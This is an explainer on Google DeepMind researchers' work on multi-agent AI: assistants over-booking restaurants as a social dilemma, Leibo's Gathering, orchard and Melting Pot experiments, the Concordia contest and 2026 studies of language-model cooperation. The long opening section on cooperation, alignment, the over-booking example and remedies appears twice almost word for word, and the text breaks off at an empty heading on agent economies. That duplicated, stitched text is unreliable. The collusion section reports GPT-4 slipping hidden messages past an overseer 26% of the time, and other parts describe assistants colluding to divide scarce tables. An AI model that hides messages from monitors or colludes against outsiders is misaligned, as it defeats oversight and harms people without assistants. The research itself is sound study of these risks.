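# Google DeepMind researchers on multi-agent dynamics and agent economies

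## Why assistants that serve their users well can still harm everyone

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Since 2017, several of its researchers have argued that AI systems that are harmless alone can do harm together. Joel Leibo runs experiments in which artificial agents learn to cooperate or to exploit one another. Iason Gabriel, of the laboratory's ethics research team, led a book-length study of AI assistants. Nenad Tomašev also worked on that study and has written about economies made up of AI agents. All three write as researchers, and their papers do not set company policy. Press coverage can blur this difference. Axios, for example, credited Gabriel's study to Google in the headline *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024).

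An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. An AI assistant is an agent that acts on behalf of a particular user, for instance by checking her calendar, searching for restaurants and filling in the booking form. A social dilemma is a situation, such as overfishing, in which each party gains by defecting (putting its own interest first), yet all do worse if all defect. An emergent failure is a harm that arises from interaction among agents and that nobody can see by testing each agent alone.

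### The argument about cooperation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on cooperation by Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Gabriel. The chapter continues the research agenda of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Leibo and his co-authors urged AI researchers to study how agents can jointly improve their welfare.

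The argument begins with how Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant's function, which is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf and in line with that user's expectations. The definition doesn't include other people's expectations.

But users want different things. Hughes and his co-authors imagine that Rita and Robert are meeting for dinner and have each asked an assistant to find a restaurant. She loves Japanese food and he prefers Italian, and the town may have only a sushi place and a pizzeria. The assistants could trade preferences or roll dice, or the faster one could book first and insist. Knowing exactly what Rita wants does not determine which of these her assistant should do.

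Rita and Robert at least both want to eat together. In a social dilemma the conflict is sharper, because the choice that is best for each user is bad for everyone once everyone makes it. Law deals with some of these cases, such as paying for goods in a shop, and developers can build the law into an assistant as a constraint. Other cases are hard to write into law. Hughes and his co-authors mention how far a country should give up polluting energy, and whether to buy a ticket for a fireworks show that is perfectly visible from the street.

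People get through many such situations because norms and concern for their reputation restrain them. Someone who phones six restaurants and later cancels five of the bookings faces five awkward conversations. An assistant can make and cancel the same bookings in seconds, and the same restraints may not apply to it. Assistants could therefore give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the usual restraints. The chapter's precedent is ticket-buying software, which bought tickets in bulk for resale and skewed the market against ordinary buyers. If this is right, users can all end up worse off even when each assistant does exactly what its user asked.

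Most of these steps are hard to dispute, but the claim about missing restraints is a prediction about how assistants will behave, and in 2024 there was little evidence to check it against. Gabriel and colleagues call their method speculative. Assistants that book tables have since reached the public, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated requests. This does not show that assistants hold spare bookings or that diners are worse off.

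### Why obedience to the user is not enough

In the book's chapter on alignment, Gabriel and Keeling ask what an assistant should be aligned with. The obvious answer is the user's instructions or preferences. They propose a relation among four parties instead: the user, the assistant, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They list six ways this can happen:

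- the assistant over the user, or over society
- the developer over the user, or over society
- the user over society
- society over the user

They add harms that benefit nobody, such as a plain malfunction.

Obedience prevents only some of the problems on this list. An assistant that hoards restaurant tables for its user is fully obedient but favours the user over society. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They find the same gap in the popular standard that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which gives little guidance when helping one person get a scarce good means that another goes without. The list also includes favouring society over the user, so a government can't solve the problem simply by making assistants serve collective ends.

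Much depends on what "disproportionately" means. Gabriel and Keeling argue that the standard should come from principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. This procedure leaves particular cases open, and it is especially hard to apply to diffuse harms, because anyone judging a single spare booking by a single assistant would probably call it a trivial nuisance.

### A constructed example

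In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, ten assistants each serve one user and book from a shared pool of restaurant tables. Each assistant can either hold one table or over-book by holding spare bookings so that its user can decide later. A user's payoff is 10, plus 2 if their own assistant over-books, minus 1 for each other assistant that does.

| Assistants that over-book | Payoff to each over-booker's user | Payoff to each other user | Total |
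|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 93 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 79 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 72 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 37 |
| 10 | 3 | – | 30 |

Over-booking adds 2 to the user's own payoff whatever the other nine assistants do, so a faithful assistant over-books. But it also takes 1 from each of the other nine people, so every decision to over-book lowers the total by 7. Once four assistants over-book, even their own users get less than the 10 they would have had if no assistant did. When all ten over-book, everyone gets 3.

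This is both a social dilemma and an emergent failure. A developer who tests one assistant alone sees a payoff of 12 with over-booking and 10 without, and may reasonably conclude that over-booking serves the user better.

Hughes and his co-authors describe the same gap more generally. Aligning an assistant with its user is a constrained optimisation problem, in which the assistant must find the best action for this person within certain limits. Cooperation involves a dynamical system, because many people and assistants keep adjusting to one another, and the problem is to work out where they settle. In the example, they settle at 3. Leibo's experiments test whether agents that learn by trial and error drift to such outcomes.

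### The remedies

Hughes and his co-authors point out that software can make commitments that others can verify, for example by exposing its code. Suppose each assistant commits to holding one table as long as the other nine do the same. An assistant that over-books then faces nine others doing the same and gets 3 instead of 12, so it does better to hold one table. But if one assistant over-books because of a fault, the others follow and everyone gets 3.

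A partial pact is more robust. If some assistants restrain themselves whatever the others do, each of their users gets a payoff equal to the number of restrained assistants, so a pact of four gives its members' users more than the 3 that everyone gets without one. But users of the six outsiders then get 7 each, and any member could gain its user 2 by leaving, so the pact has to be binding.

An assistant can also use commitment to force others to give way. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and one can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other can swerve. Hughes and his co-authors expect the assistants that do best for their own users to be those that commit fastest and most firmly, leaving other people to yield.

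**Institutions.** If restaurants always catch over-booking, a cancellation fee of more than 2 points makes restraint the better choice for every user. If they catch one case in four, the fee has to exceed 8, so enforcement matters as much as the rule. The rules are also unsettled. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables, but Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, was still asking how the law applied to the newer apps. Some websites have started to block agents altogether, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. A block is easier to enforce than a fee, but it also shuts out restrained assistants.

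**Norms and design.** Developers could instead build assistants that give some weight to other people, and in the example a small weight is enough. An assistant that counts a stranger's loss a quarter as much as its user's would hold back, because nine quarters is more than 2. Real norms are harder to handle because they change and differ from place to place. Hughes and his co-authors want assistants that can apply norms in unfamiliar situations and learn new ones.

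Training can plausibly instil such a disposition, and also its opposite. In *Social Priors* (2026), language models played a trust game in which they could send part of $10 to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it. After a record of ten reciprocal exchanges, the models' training still affected how much they sent. Models with prosocial training sent about $8.60 whether the partner was a generic person or the user of an AI assistant. Models with antisocial training sent $7.30 to the person and $3.70 to the assistant's user, though results for this group varied considerably between training runs.

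The greater difficulty is getting every developer to go along. A considerate assistant among nine over-bookers leaves its user with a payoff of 1.

### Would users choose an assistant that yields?

In the example, a user always gains 2 points by switching from a considerate assistant to a purely loyal one, so users would not choose the considerate one. Gabriel and colleagues see a similar commercial pressure to build assistants that over-optimise for what users like, because that makes a product successful.

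Real users give up some payoff for other things they value. In the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI adviser whose suggestions they could override to an AI delegate that got better results. Human judgement also leaned towards fairness, which somewhat reduced the total gain. But an assistant that quietly gives way on its user's behalf takes away control, which is one of the things users value. On this thin evidence, users might accept an assistant that asks before yielding more readily than one that doesn't.

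## Why assistants that serve their users well can still harm everyone

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since 2017, several of its researchers have argued that AI systems that are harmless alone can do harm together. Joel Leibo runs experiments in which artificial agents learn to cooperate or to exploit one another. Iason Gabriel, of the laboratory's ethics research team, led a book-length study of AI assistants. Nenad Tomašev worked on that study and has also written about economies made up of AI agents. Their papers are research and do not set company policy. Press coverage can blur this difference. For example, the headline of a 2024 Axios article, *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*, credited Gabriel's study to Google.

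An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. An AI assistant is an AI agent that acts on behalf of a particular user, for instance by checking her calendar and booking a restaurant. A social dilemma is a situation, such as overfishing, in which each party gains by defecting (putting its own interest first), yet all do worse if all defect. An emergent failure is a harm that arises from interaction among agents and that testing each agent alone would not reveal.

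### The argument about cooperation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter on cooperation by Edward Hughes, Geoff Keeling, Allan Dafoe and Gabriel. The chapter continues the research agenda of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), in which Leibo and colleagues urged AI researchers to study how agents can jointly improve their welfare.

The argument starts with how Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant. They define it by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions on a user's behalf and in line with that user's expectations. The definition doesn't include anyone else's expectations.

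Users want different things. Hughes and his co-authors imagine Rita and Robert, who are meeting for dinner and have each asked an assistant to find a restaurant. Rita loves Japanese food, Robert prefers Italian, and the town may have only a sushi place and a pizzeria. The assistants could trade preferences or roll dice, or the faster one could book first and insist. Rita's assistant could know exactly what she wants and still not know which of these it should do.

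Rita and Robert both want to eat together, but in a social dilemma the conflict is sharper, because the choice that is best for each user is bad for everyone if they all make it. The law covers some of these cases, like paying for goods in a shop, and developers can constrain an assistant to follow it. Hughes and his co-authors mention others that are hard to codify, such as how far a country should give up polluting energy, or whether to buy a ticket for a fireworks show that is perfectly visible from the street.

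People get through many such situations because norms and reputation restrain them. Someone who books six restaurants by phone and later cancels five has to have five awkward conversations. An assistant can do the same in seconds, and norms and reputation may not restrain it. Assistants could therefore give many people a powerful means of pursuing their own interest without the usual restraints. The chapter's precedent is ticket-buying software, which bought tickets in bulk for resale and skewed the market against ordinary buyers. If this is right, all users can end up worse off even when each assistant does exactly what its user asked.

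Most of these steps are hard to dispute. The claim about missing restraints is easier to dispute because it is a prediction about how assistants will behave, and Gabriel and colleagues themselves call their method speculative. Assistants that book tables have since reached the public, and Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated requests. This does not show that assistants hold spare bookings or that diners are worse off.

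### Why obedience to the user is not enough

In the book's chapter on alignment, Gabriel and Keeling ask what an assistant should align with. The obvious answer is the user's instructions or preferences. They propose a relation among four parties instead: the user, the assistant, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They list six ways this can happen:

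- the assistant over the user, or over society
- the developer over the user, or over society
- the user over society
- society over the user

They add harms that benefit nobody, such as a plain malfunction.

Obedience prevents only some of the failures on this list. An assistant that hoards restaurant tables for its user obeys perfectly but still favours the user over society. Gabriel and Keeling want assistants to be "loyal but not too loyal". They find the same gap in the popular standard that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, because it gives little guidance when helping one person get a scarce good means another goes without. The list also includes favouring society over the user, so a government cannot simply require assistants to serve collective ends.

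Gabriel and Keeling argue that the standard for what counts as "disproportionately" should come from principles that a society reaches through fair deliberation. This procedure leaves particular cases open. It is especially hard to apply to diffuse harms, because anyone judging a single spare booking by one assistant would probably call it a trivial nuisance.

### A constructed example

In an invented example with simple numbers, ten assistants, each with one user, book from a shared pool of restaurant tables. Each assistant can either hold one table or over-book by holding spare bookings so its user can decide later. A user's payoff is 10, plus 2 if their own assistant over-books, minus 1 for each other assistant that does.

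| Assistants that over-book | Payoff to each over-booker's user | Payoff to each other user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 93 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 79 |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | 72 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 37 |
| 10 | 3 | – | 30 |

Over-booking adds 2 to the user's own payoff whatever the other nine assistants do, so a purely faithful assistant over-books. But over-booking also takes 1 from each of the nine other people, which lowers the total by 7. Once four assistants over-book, even their own users get less than the 10 they would have had if no assistant did. When all ten over-book, everyone gets 3.

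This is both a social dilemma and an emergent failure. A developer who tests one assistant alone sees a payoff of 12 with over-booking and 10 without, and may reasonably conclude that over-booking serves the user better.

Hughes and his co-authors describe the same gap more generally. Aligning an assistant with its user is a constrained optimisation problem, in which the assistant must find the best action for that person within certain limits. Cooperation involves a dynamical system, so the problem is to work out where many people and assistants settle as they keep adjusting to one another. In the example they settle at 3. Leibo's experiments test whether agents that learn by trial and error drift to such outcomes.

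### The remedies

Hughes and his co-authors point out that software can make commitments that others can verify. Suppose each assistant commits to holding one table as long as the other nine do the same. An assistant that over-books now faces nine others doing the same and gets 3 instead of 12, so it does better to hold one table. But a single faulty assistant leaves everyone with 3.

A partial pact is sturdier. If some assistants restrain themselves whatever the others do, each of their users gets a payoff equal to the number of restrained assistants, so a pact of four already beats the 3 that everyone gets without one. But users of the six assistants outside the pact then get 7 each, while users of the four members get 4. Any member could gain 2 for its user by leaving, so the pact has to be binding.

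An assistant can also use commitment against other people. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and one wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, which forces the other to swerve. Hughes and his co-authors expect the assistants that do best for their own users to be those that commit fastest and most firmly, leaving other people to give way.

Institutions can change the payoffs directly. A cancellation fee worth more than 2 points makes restraint the better choice for every user if restaurants always catch over-booking. If they catch one case in four, the fee has to exceed 8. So enforcement matters as much as the rule, and the rules are unsettled. In 2024, New York regulated services that use bots to book sought-after tables, yet Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, was still asking whether the newer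 apps complied. Some websites have started to block agents altogether, according to Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Blocking shuts out restrained assistants along with those that over-book.

Developers could instead build assistants that follow social norms and give some weight to other people. In the example, even an assistant that counts a stranger's loss at a quarter of its own user's would hold back, because nine quarters is more than 2. Real norms are harder to follow because they change over time, and Hughes and his co-authors want assistants that can apply them in unfamiliar situations and learn new ones.

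Training can plausibly instil such a disposition or its opposite. In *Social Priors* (2026), language models played a trust game in which they could send part of $10 to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return some of it. After a record of ten reciprocal exchanges, models with prosocial training sent about $8.60 whether the partner was a generic person or the user of an AI assistant. Despite the same record, models with antisocial training sent $7.30 to the person and only $3.70 to the assistant's user, though this group's results varied considerably between training runs.

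The greater difficulty is getting every developer to go along. A considerate assistant among nine over-bookers leaves its user with a payoff of 1.

### Would users choose an assistant that yields?

With the example's numbers, users would not choose a considerate assistant, because switching to a purely loyal one always gains them 2 points. Gabriel and colleagues see a similar commercial pressure to build assistants that over-optimise for what users like, because that makes a successful product.

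Real users will give up some payoff for other things they value. In the negotiation study *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people preferred an AI adviser they could override to an AI delegate that got better results. Human judgement also leaned towards fairness, which somewhat reduced the total gain. But an assistant that quietly gives way on its user's behalf takes away control, which users also value, so one that asks first would probably be easier to sell.

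Research on delegation has produced mixed results. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent, but other experiments found that delegation made people more selfish and more willing to cheat. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) also describes a recurrent finding, called the "machine penalty", that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, so an assistant that makes concessions may get less in return than a person would.

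Assistants might also change what their users want. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, had 1,283 people play repeated games in small groups, where success depended on members' contributions. AI assistants that argued for cooperation, in terms fitted to each player's social attitudes, raised both contributions and the groups' success rate, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. When the assistants instead excused selfishness, the damage was larger and lasted much longer, which suggests that a few public-spirited products may not offset the rest.

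### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Over-booking is one of several kinds of group failure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Its long list of co-authors includes Leibo, Gabriel and Hughes, as well as researchers at universities and other laboratories. The report states that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer.

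Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, where cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, where they pull left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Each model followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have revealed no problem.

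In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be improved for some of them without leaving the others worse off. Hammond and colleagues' everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancels all but one. In the constructed example, over-booking meets this definition only when three or more assistants do it, because with just one or two, undoing it would leave their users worse off.

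Collusion is cooperation between parties that are supposed to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins then rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. The algorithms probably learned to keep prices high without being told to.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing a goal that clashes with the common good.

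Collusion is also the main worry about the remedies. Ten assistants that can make a binding agreement to hold one table each can also agree to divide the best tables among their own users every night, leaving none for people who book by phone. Verifiable commitments help with both agreements. Hughes and his co-authors raise a milder version of this worry, in which people with assistants find it easier to arrange things with one another and come to favour their own group.

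In both agreements the assistants keep their word and their users are content, but outsiders are affected differently. On Gabriel and Keeling's account, the second agreement is misaligned because it favours users over society. Reading the assistants' messages may not be enough to detect this. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4, a model from 2023, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 managed 18%. Hughes and colleagues recommend monitoring effects on society as a whole, including on people who do not use assistants. For the restaurants, that would mean checking how many tables someone without an assistant can still get.

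## What experiments with learning agents found

The over-booking example assumes that each assistant picks whatever is best for its user. In Joel Leibo's experiments, the agents start with no strategy, and the researchers watch what they learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that bring it reward. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so the behaviour that earns one agent the most reward keeps changing as the others learn.

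### A test for dilemmas that unfold over time

Textbook social dilemmas give each player a single choice, to cooperate or defect. Real ones rarely look like that. A fishing crew overfishes through thousands of small decisions, and it has to be good at fishing to do so. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma played out over many steps, where cooperating and defecting are learned courses of behaviour. Their test uses four payoffs from a two-player game:

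- R, for each player when both cooperate
- P, for each player when both defect
- S, for a player who cooperates and is exploited
- T, for a player who exploits a cooperator

The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. 2R > T + S means that two players do better by cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. If T > R, players have a motive of greed, because they do better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. If P > S, they have a motive of fear, because a player facing a defector does better by defecting too. A standard prisoner's dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, has both motives. Chicken has only the motive of greed.

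Leibo and colleagues estimated these payoffs because nobody can work them out from the rules of a game that lasts a thousand steps. They trained agents under different conditions and sorted them into cooperators and defectors by a measure such as how often the agents attacked. Then they had the two kinds play against each other and averaged the rewards.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. With enough apples, a player can't pick them all anyway and gains nothing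 by removing its rival.

In the game Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger. Some wolves met up before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks, as a rough stand-in for cognitive capacity. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. They argue that larger networks helped agents learn the harder skill in each game, which was hitting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting as a pair rather than alone in Wolfpack. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so one could not have predicted the difference from the payoffs alone.

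This complicates Hammond and colleagues' expectation that conflict could get worse as agents become more capable, because capability helped in Wolfpack. But the networks were tiny, with a default of two hidden layers of 32 units, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for what happens at the scale of modern systems.

### An orchard that collapsed and recovered

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied twelve agents sharing an orchard. Leibo was a joint lead author. At each step, an empty spot with more than four apples nearby had a 10% chance of growing a new one. With one or two nearby the chance was 1%, and with none it was zero, so once an agent took the last apple in a patch, no more grew there until the game restarted. As before, the agents could fire a beam that removed anyone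 it hit for 25 steps.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, but a group of twelve at first did not. For about 900 rounds the group's agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard about halfway through each round. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. This is an emergent failure, because the group did worse as each agent became more skilled at its own task. The comparison with the lone agent is inexact because the group had a larger map.

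The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 rounds because the agents learned to shoot one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were abundant. Some agents were always out of the game, so fewer were picking at any time and the orchard survived. The total harvest ended slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples.

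Fighting was still a poor solution for the group. Late in training, an agent did better by shooting than by holding fire, whatever the others did, but average reward was highest when seven agents held fire.

The outcome could also be unequal. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents could shoot. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the others depleted the remaining land. In another, all twelve could shoot, but walls divided the orchard into areas with one entrance each. The first agent to learn to guard an entrance took most of the apples. Its lead eventually faded if the areas were equally fertile, but if one area was richer, the other agents never caught up. Without walls, or with several entrances to each area, learning first gave no such advantage.

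Perolat and colleagues point out that real fisheries have also settled on territories. They acknowledge that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to an official, which is how people usually manage a shared resource.

### Melting Pot and the test with strangers

Agents that always train together can become so used to one another that they fail with unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of tests for this problem.

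1. The designers build a game environment, with a map, objects and rules. In Clean Up, for example, players earn reward only by picking fruit, but the fruit stops growing if nobody cleans the river.
2. Researchers train a group of agents in this environment by any method they like. These agents are the focal population, the ones under evaluation.
3. The designers separately train a background population of unfamiliar agents with particular habits. One of those in Clean Up cleans only when others are cleaning.
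4. The two populations meet in a test, and the focal agents can't do any further training for it. They may be the majority, hosting a few strangers, or the minority, visiting a group with its own conventions. In a separate test with no strangers, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what happens if everyone behaves like that.
5. The score is the average return (total reward) of the focal population only. To compare tests, the researchers rescale it so that 0 is roughly the result of acting at random and 1 is roughly that of an agent trained on the test itself.

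In an invented example, three focal agents share an orchard with one stranger. Random agents would average 4 apples there, and agents trained on the test would average 16.

| Focal population | Focal returns | Stranger's return | Focal average | Rescaled score | Total apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 14, 13, 12 | 1 | 13 | 0.75 | 40 |
| Prosocial | 10, 10, 10 | 18 | 10 | 0.50 | 48 |

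The selfish agents' score is (13 − 4) / (16 − 4) = 0.75. They win the test although the four players together collect fewer apples and the stranger gets almost nothing.

The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 environments and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 environments and more than 250 tests. Both teams compared selfish learners, which received only their own reward, with prosocial learners, which received the group's average reward.

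Prosocial learners scored worse overall. In some games they had learned only to cooperate, so strangers who defected could exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to learn whether its own actions helped, so some became free riders. Yet in Clean Up, only prosocial learners did significantly better than chance. In the 2022 tests they also did better in several other dilemmas, including an open orchard like the one Perolat and colleagues studied.

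Prosocial learners scored poorly partly because the main score leaves out what strangers earn. In the 2021 experiments, strangers earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' returns separately, as a hint of how trained agents might affect people.

These results are now part of the field's history, because the agents learned everything from scratch inside one game, whereas today's assistants start from language models trained on a great deal of human text. Researchers still use the games. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) uses Clean Up and a shared orchard to train small language models, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places language-model agents in open-ended versions of both.

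### Concordia and its contest

Concordia is a simulator in which language-model agents act by describing what they try to do, and a "game master" program determines what happens. Leibo and others used it to apply Melting Pot's central idea to language models in a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

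In the contest's five settings, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, reality-show contestants played social dilemmas, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as memory and planning routines. They could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 they had not seen.

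The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

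Smith and colleagues caution that several teams had scored much higher during practice, so their agents may have been fitted too closely to the public scenarios. The contest also tested only one small model, which sometimes produced no meaningful output. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

### Newer models in similar games

Tests from 2026 cover many more models and show large differences between them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. Which company made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that, in a game where players contribute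 to a common pot, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, cooperated 99.7% of the time in that game, so a low rate in one experiment does not show that all of a company's models rarely cooperate.

Other studies found mostly cooperative models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 model and prompt combinations. But this cooperation can be fragile. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma a model could see. The open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see eighty. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time at every history length tested.

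The models also don't behave much like people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier human experiments, in which people cooperated in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices. Every model either cooperated at a rate well above this range or never cooperated. In repeated contribution games, people typically give less as the rounds go on, but only one of eleven models did.

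For assistants, differences in how much they cooperate matter more than any average, because users will bring assistants from different companies to the same restaurants and markets, and a highly cooperative one may meet another that almost never cooperates. Willis, Zhao and colleagues, including Leibo, warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) that competitive pressure may push deployed systems towards aggressive behaviour.

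### From small games to deployed agents

Small games are good for showing that a failure is possible and how it happens. The orchard collapsed even though none of its agents was faulty, and watching one agent's reward would not have explained why. Small games also let researchers change one thing at a time. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), for instance, puts one language model in a group with five scripted partners to test whether the model responds to what others do or follows a fixed habit. The difference matters for deployment because a model that cooperates out of habit can be exploited, and sanctions may not change the behaviour of one that defects out of habit.

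We can't infer from the games how often such failures will happen outside them. The designer fixes the payoffs, and players usually have no contracts, courts or customers who can leave. A real assistant also has to detect that it is in a social dilemma, which is hard when the task is to book a table. Language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognise the textbook game and give the textbook answer. An assistant that cooperates 70% of the time in such a game won't necessarily show restraint in 70% of its bookings.

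### Norms without shared values

Leibo later studied what could hold a mixed group of people and AI systems together. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies function because laws, courts and norms settle conflicts or prevent them. They define a norm as a behaviour that a community encourages through an established pattern of sanctions, meaning expressions of approval or disapproval. Members of rival parties, for example, can pass laws together because they follow the legislature's rules, even if they agree on little else. The paper rejects the common answer that shared values, which developers would discover and build into AI, could hold the group together. It argues that people in any real society disagree about fundamental values, and that more discussion will not remove the disagreement.

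Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply this to AI safety. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress as sewing together a "polychrome quilt" of different communities, and they propose four design principles:

- AI systems should have enough information about their situation to judge what is appropriate there. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for technical support.
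- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Authority over AI should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

The early experiments support only part of this account. The orchard agents reached a stable arrangement without shared values, but they shot rivals for their own benefit. Leibo and colleagues hold that norms depend on enforcement by third parties, so in their view this arrangement did not rest on norms. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) gives the account more support. It reports that learning agents became better at enforcing and obeying rules when some of the rules were pointless.

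That finding also raises the main objection, which is that agents that can learn to enforce pointless rules can learn to enforce harmful ones. Assistants that divide the best tables among their own users, and shut out any assistant that doesn't go along, would be following a norm. The 2024 paper concedes the general point in a section on "pathological appropriateness". It notes that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms of politeness can protect an authoritarian government by discouraging political talk. It also says that the way norms form places few limits on their content.

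In reply to the related charge of relativism, Leibo and colleagues say that the content of norms varies but the methods for managing conflict can be studied rigorously. They add that societies can defend some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, without claiming that those limits are timeless truths. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that their view permits any norm. It helps less when an unjust norm causes no open conflict, which can happen when the people it harms are too weak to resist. Gabriel and Keeling's standard of fair deliberation at least gives those people grounds for complaint.

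Sanctions may also fail to increase cooperation. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* let models pay to punish other players, which is supposed to raise contributions to the common pot. Models bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on it. This is a correlation across eleven models, so it does not prove that punishment caused the fall. But a developer who expects assistants to sanction one another would need to test whether doing so increases cooperation.

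## Agent economies: how trouble could spread and how markets might be designed

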